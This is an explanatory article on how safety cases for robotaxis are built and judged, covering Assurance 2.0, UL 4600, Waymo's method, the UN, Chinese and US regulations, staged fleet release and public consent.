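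### Assurance 2.0: when doubts have been answered

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed Assurance 2.0, a stricter way to build and judge safety cases. Developers must search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim or argument might be wrong, and record and investigate each one. They may find that a defeater is mistaken, change the system or the claim to remove it, or accept it as a residual doubt and explain why.

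The case is good enough when its justification is "indefeasible", meaning that the assessors have looked thoroughly and know of no remaining doubt that would change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby also want the narrower claims to imply the main claim logically wherever possible. In the robotaxi fragment, the developers would therefore have to state that the track tests represent every kind of collision that matters, and a reviewer could challenge that statement.

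Evidence is judged partly by how well it distinguishes a true claim from a false one. If 99% of safe cars and 95% of unsafe cars would pass a test, a pass is only weak evidence that a car is safe.

Small doubts can also add up. If a case depends on 20 claims, each with a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. Assessors therefore have to consider the residual doubts together as well as one by one.

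Bloomfield and Rushby do not think a single number can express confidence in a safety case. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods for calculating such a number and showed that the methods could give implausible results. Assurance 2.0 therefore still depends on judgement. A case may have no unanswered doubts because its reviewers were thorough or because they lacked imagination, and a record of the doubts they investigated helps an outsider tell which.

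### UL 4600 and Waymo's method

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main technical author. It lists topics a safety case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it does not set a pass mark or a number of test miles. Developers may depart from many of its items if they explain why.

The standard also asks developers to attach measurable warning signs, called safety performance indicators, to their claims. In the fragment above, the limit is one person ending up under or against the car per 50 million miles. If this happened twice in the first 10 million miles, the claim would probably be false, because a car exactly at the limit would have less than a 2% chance of two or more such events in that distance. The company would have to revise its case even if the car had stayed still both times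 and caused no further injury.

Liu and colleagues argue that UL 4600 and the ISO standards focus on the vehicle's own functions and don't adequately cover how it interacts with traffic. A safety case can include evidence about that interaction, but under UL 4600 the developer largely chooses which tests to run.

Waymo's 2023 paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* groups hazards into three layers: architectural hazards, such as a sensor with too short a range; behavioural hazards, such as an unsafe turn; and hazards of daily operation, such as a passenger leaving a door open. Waymo sets criteria for each layer. To judge whether the safety case is credible, reviewers work down from the main claim to check whether meeting all the criteria would establish that the risk is reasonable, and up from the data to check whether the evidence is trustworthy, for example whether a simulator reproduces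 real crashes accurately.

In 2025 Waymo published guidelines for approving each software release. The criteria include predicted collision risk, collision-avoidance tests, compliance with traffic rules, and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. Koopman's concern about positive risk balance was that a good average could hide a specific weakness. Considering the criteria separately makes this less likely.

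Outsiders cannot reproduce Waymo's decision, because the company has not published all its thresholds and results. Liu and colleagues think developers have released too little information about their testing for an independent assessment. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes suggests that its process controls average crash risk well. The process has a worse record on specific behaviours, because it approved software with defects that later led to recalls. Besides the recalls over school buses and floods, Waymo recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway service after some drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

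### What regulators ask to see

**United Nations.** The rules the UN forum approved in June 2026 have two versions. One, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's vehicle approvals. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the other falls under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition, and the United States, China and Canada voted under that agreement.

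Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the members (at least 13 of 62) object.

Manufacturers will have to operate an audited safety management system, present a safety case and monitor their vehicles in service. The rules rely on these measures more than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* regulation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, found general requirements, such as driving that "shall not cause a collision", but no numerical safety targets. Authorities can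 demand demonstrations, audits or further tests if the evidence does not convince them. In November, seven parties, including the United States, China and the European Union, proposed work on amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

**China.** The mandatory standard GB 44721-2026 takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers Level 3 systems, which need a human to take over on request, and Level 4 systems, which do not. Both must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes three checks: a review of the company's ability to manage safety, an audit of its safety documents, and confirmatory tests by a third party in simulation, on a track and on the road.

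China may add a separate test of whether vehicles obey traffic rules. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, notes that a draft traffic law would require vehicles to pass such a test before production or import. The government published draft test methods in September.

**United States.** Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and no federal agency has to approve an ADS before it goes on sale. By law, these standards must be specific and objective. The existing ones cover equipment such as brake pedals and mirrors, not how well software drives. NHTSA now plans to define "behavioral competencies" for autonomous vehicles, with tests to measure them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Claims Journal that he wanted to finish this work before the end of President Trump's term.

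The proposed SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. A House subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11 in February 2026, and Congress Docket (2026) lists no later action. Under an earlier draft, manufacturers would have certified their own safety cases, Smart Cities Dive reported. Without an outside reviewer, self-certification would offer little protection against confirmation bias.

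### Prescribed tests or an audited safety case

Morrison wants objective standards so that a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. Prescribed tests also let regulators test every company the same way, and a failure is hard to explain away. Tests of ordinary driving conditions can be useful. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

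Developers can tune a car to pass a published test without making it much safer in other situations. Testers can reduce this problem by varying speeds and positions and keeping some cases secret. The tests would still miss unknown hazards and be too few to measure rare failures.

A safety case can address one vehicle's sensors, software and city, and the company must explain in it why its tests are adequate. Its value depends heavily on the auditors, who need time, expertise and access to the underlying data. Without these, they may check only that the documents are complete. Two companies' cases are also hard to compare, because they may rest on different claims and measures.

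The two approaches work best together, because prescribed tests can catch basic incompetence and a safety case can cover what the tests leave out. China's standard combines them. Sifakis told Xiao that China's rules and compliance tests may slow the technology down but will be an advantage in the long run. He criticised the American reliance on manufacturers' own published statistics, because there are no clear rules for using them to demonstrate safety.

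### Staged release

Some evidence can come only from driving without a human in the car, on a larger scale than any test fleet reaches. Companies therefore usually release a robotaxi in stages. They may begin with a safety driver, then carry employees in a driverless car, then open a small area to the public, and later add more cars, faster roads and worse weather. At each stage they compare the cars' record with the safety case's predictions.

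A company has more options at each stage than yes or no. Song and colleagues propose a process in which it can also narrow the ODD, collect more data or redesign the system, although nobody has yet tried the whole process in an industrial project. Waymo narrowed its ODD when it suspended freeway service.

The right fleet size is a compromise. Suppose an unknown fault causes one serious crash per 10 million miles, each car drives 50,000 miles a year, and the company needs a week after the first crash to find the fault and stop the cars.

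| Cars in the fleet | Average wait for the first such crash | Further such crashes expected during the week |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 years | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 10 weeks | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 week | 1 |
| 100,000 | 18 hours | 10 |

A small fleet does little harm but yields evidence slowly, while a very large one can hurt many people before anyone reacts. Caocao plans to expand from about 100 robotaxis to 100,000 by 2030, according to 肖. It would need to respond to problems much faster by the end of that expansion. Near misses and other warning signs can reveal some faults before the first crash.

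Companies and regulators should decide in advance what will trigger a suspension. Shanghai's 2026 rules for test and demonstration vehicles, for example, require immediate suspension after specified serious crashes. A trigger will sometimes suspend a fleet that is acceptably safe. If the tolerable rate is one serious crash per 10 million miles, a fleet at exactly that rate has a 26% chance of two or more serious crashes in its first 10 million miles. A suspension should therefore start an investigation without implying that the vehicle has failed.

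### The public as test subjects

Critics object that staged release turns the public into a test population. Volunteers in a drug trial give informed consent, and an independent board can stop the trial if too many are harmed. Robotaxi passengers choose to ride, but pedestrians don't choose to share the road with the cars and may not benefit from them.

A software fault can affect every car in a fleet, whereas a learner driver's mistake affects one car. This difference weakens the reply that nobody asks pedestrians for consent before a learner drives past them either.

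A better reply is that a robotaxi replaces a human driver who also endangers pedestrians. If good evidence indicates that the robotaxi is no more dangerous than that driver, releasing it does not increase the expected risk to pedestrians, and delaying it may lead to avoidable deaths. Because this reply depends on evidence that the company must already have, it justifies using early service to confirm and refine a safety estimate, but not to find out whether the car is safe.

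Supporters can also argue that elected governments consent on the public's behalf, as they do for other risks on the road. But the people most exposed may disagree with the authority that decides. In August 2023 a California state commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand their paid driverless services in San Francisco over the objections of city officials, who worried about cars blocking emergency crews. Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian less than two months later. The officials had stressed a different danger, but city residents bore the risk of a decision their local government had opposed.

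Public oversight also depends on honest reporting. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false accident report that left out the dragging. The UN rules will require vehicles to record safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight, so that investigators do not have to rely on the company's account alone.
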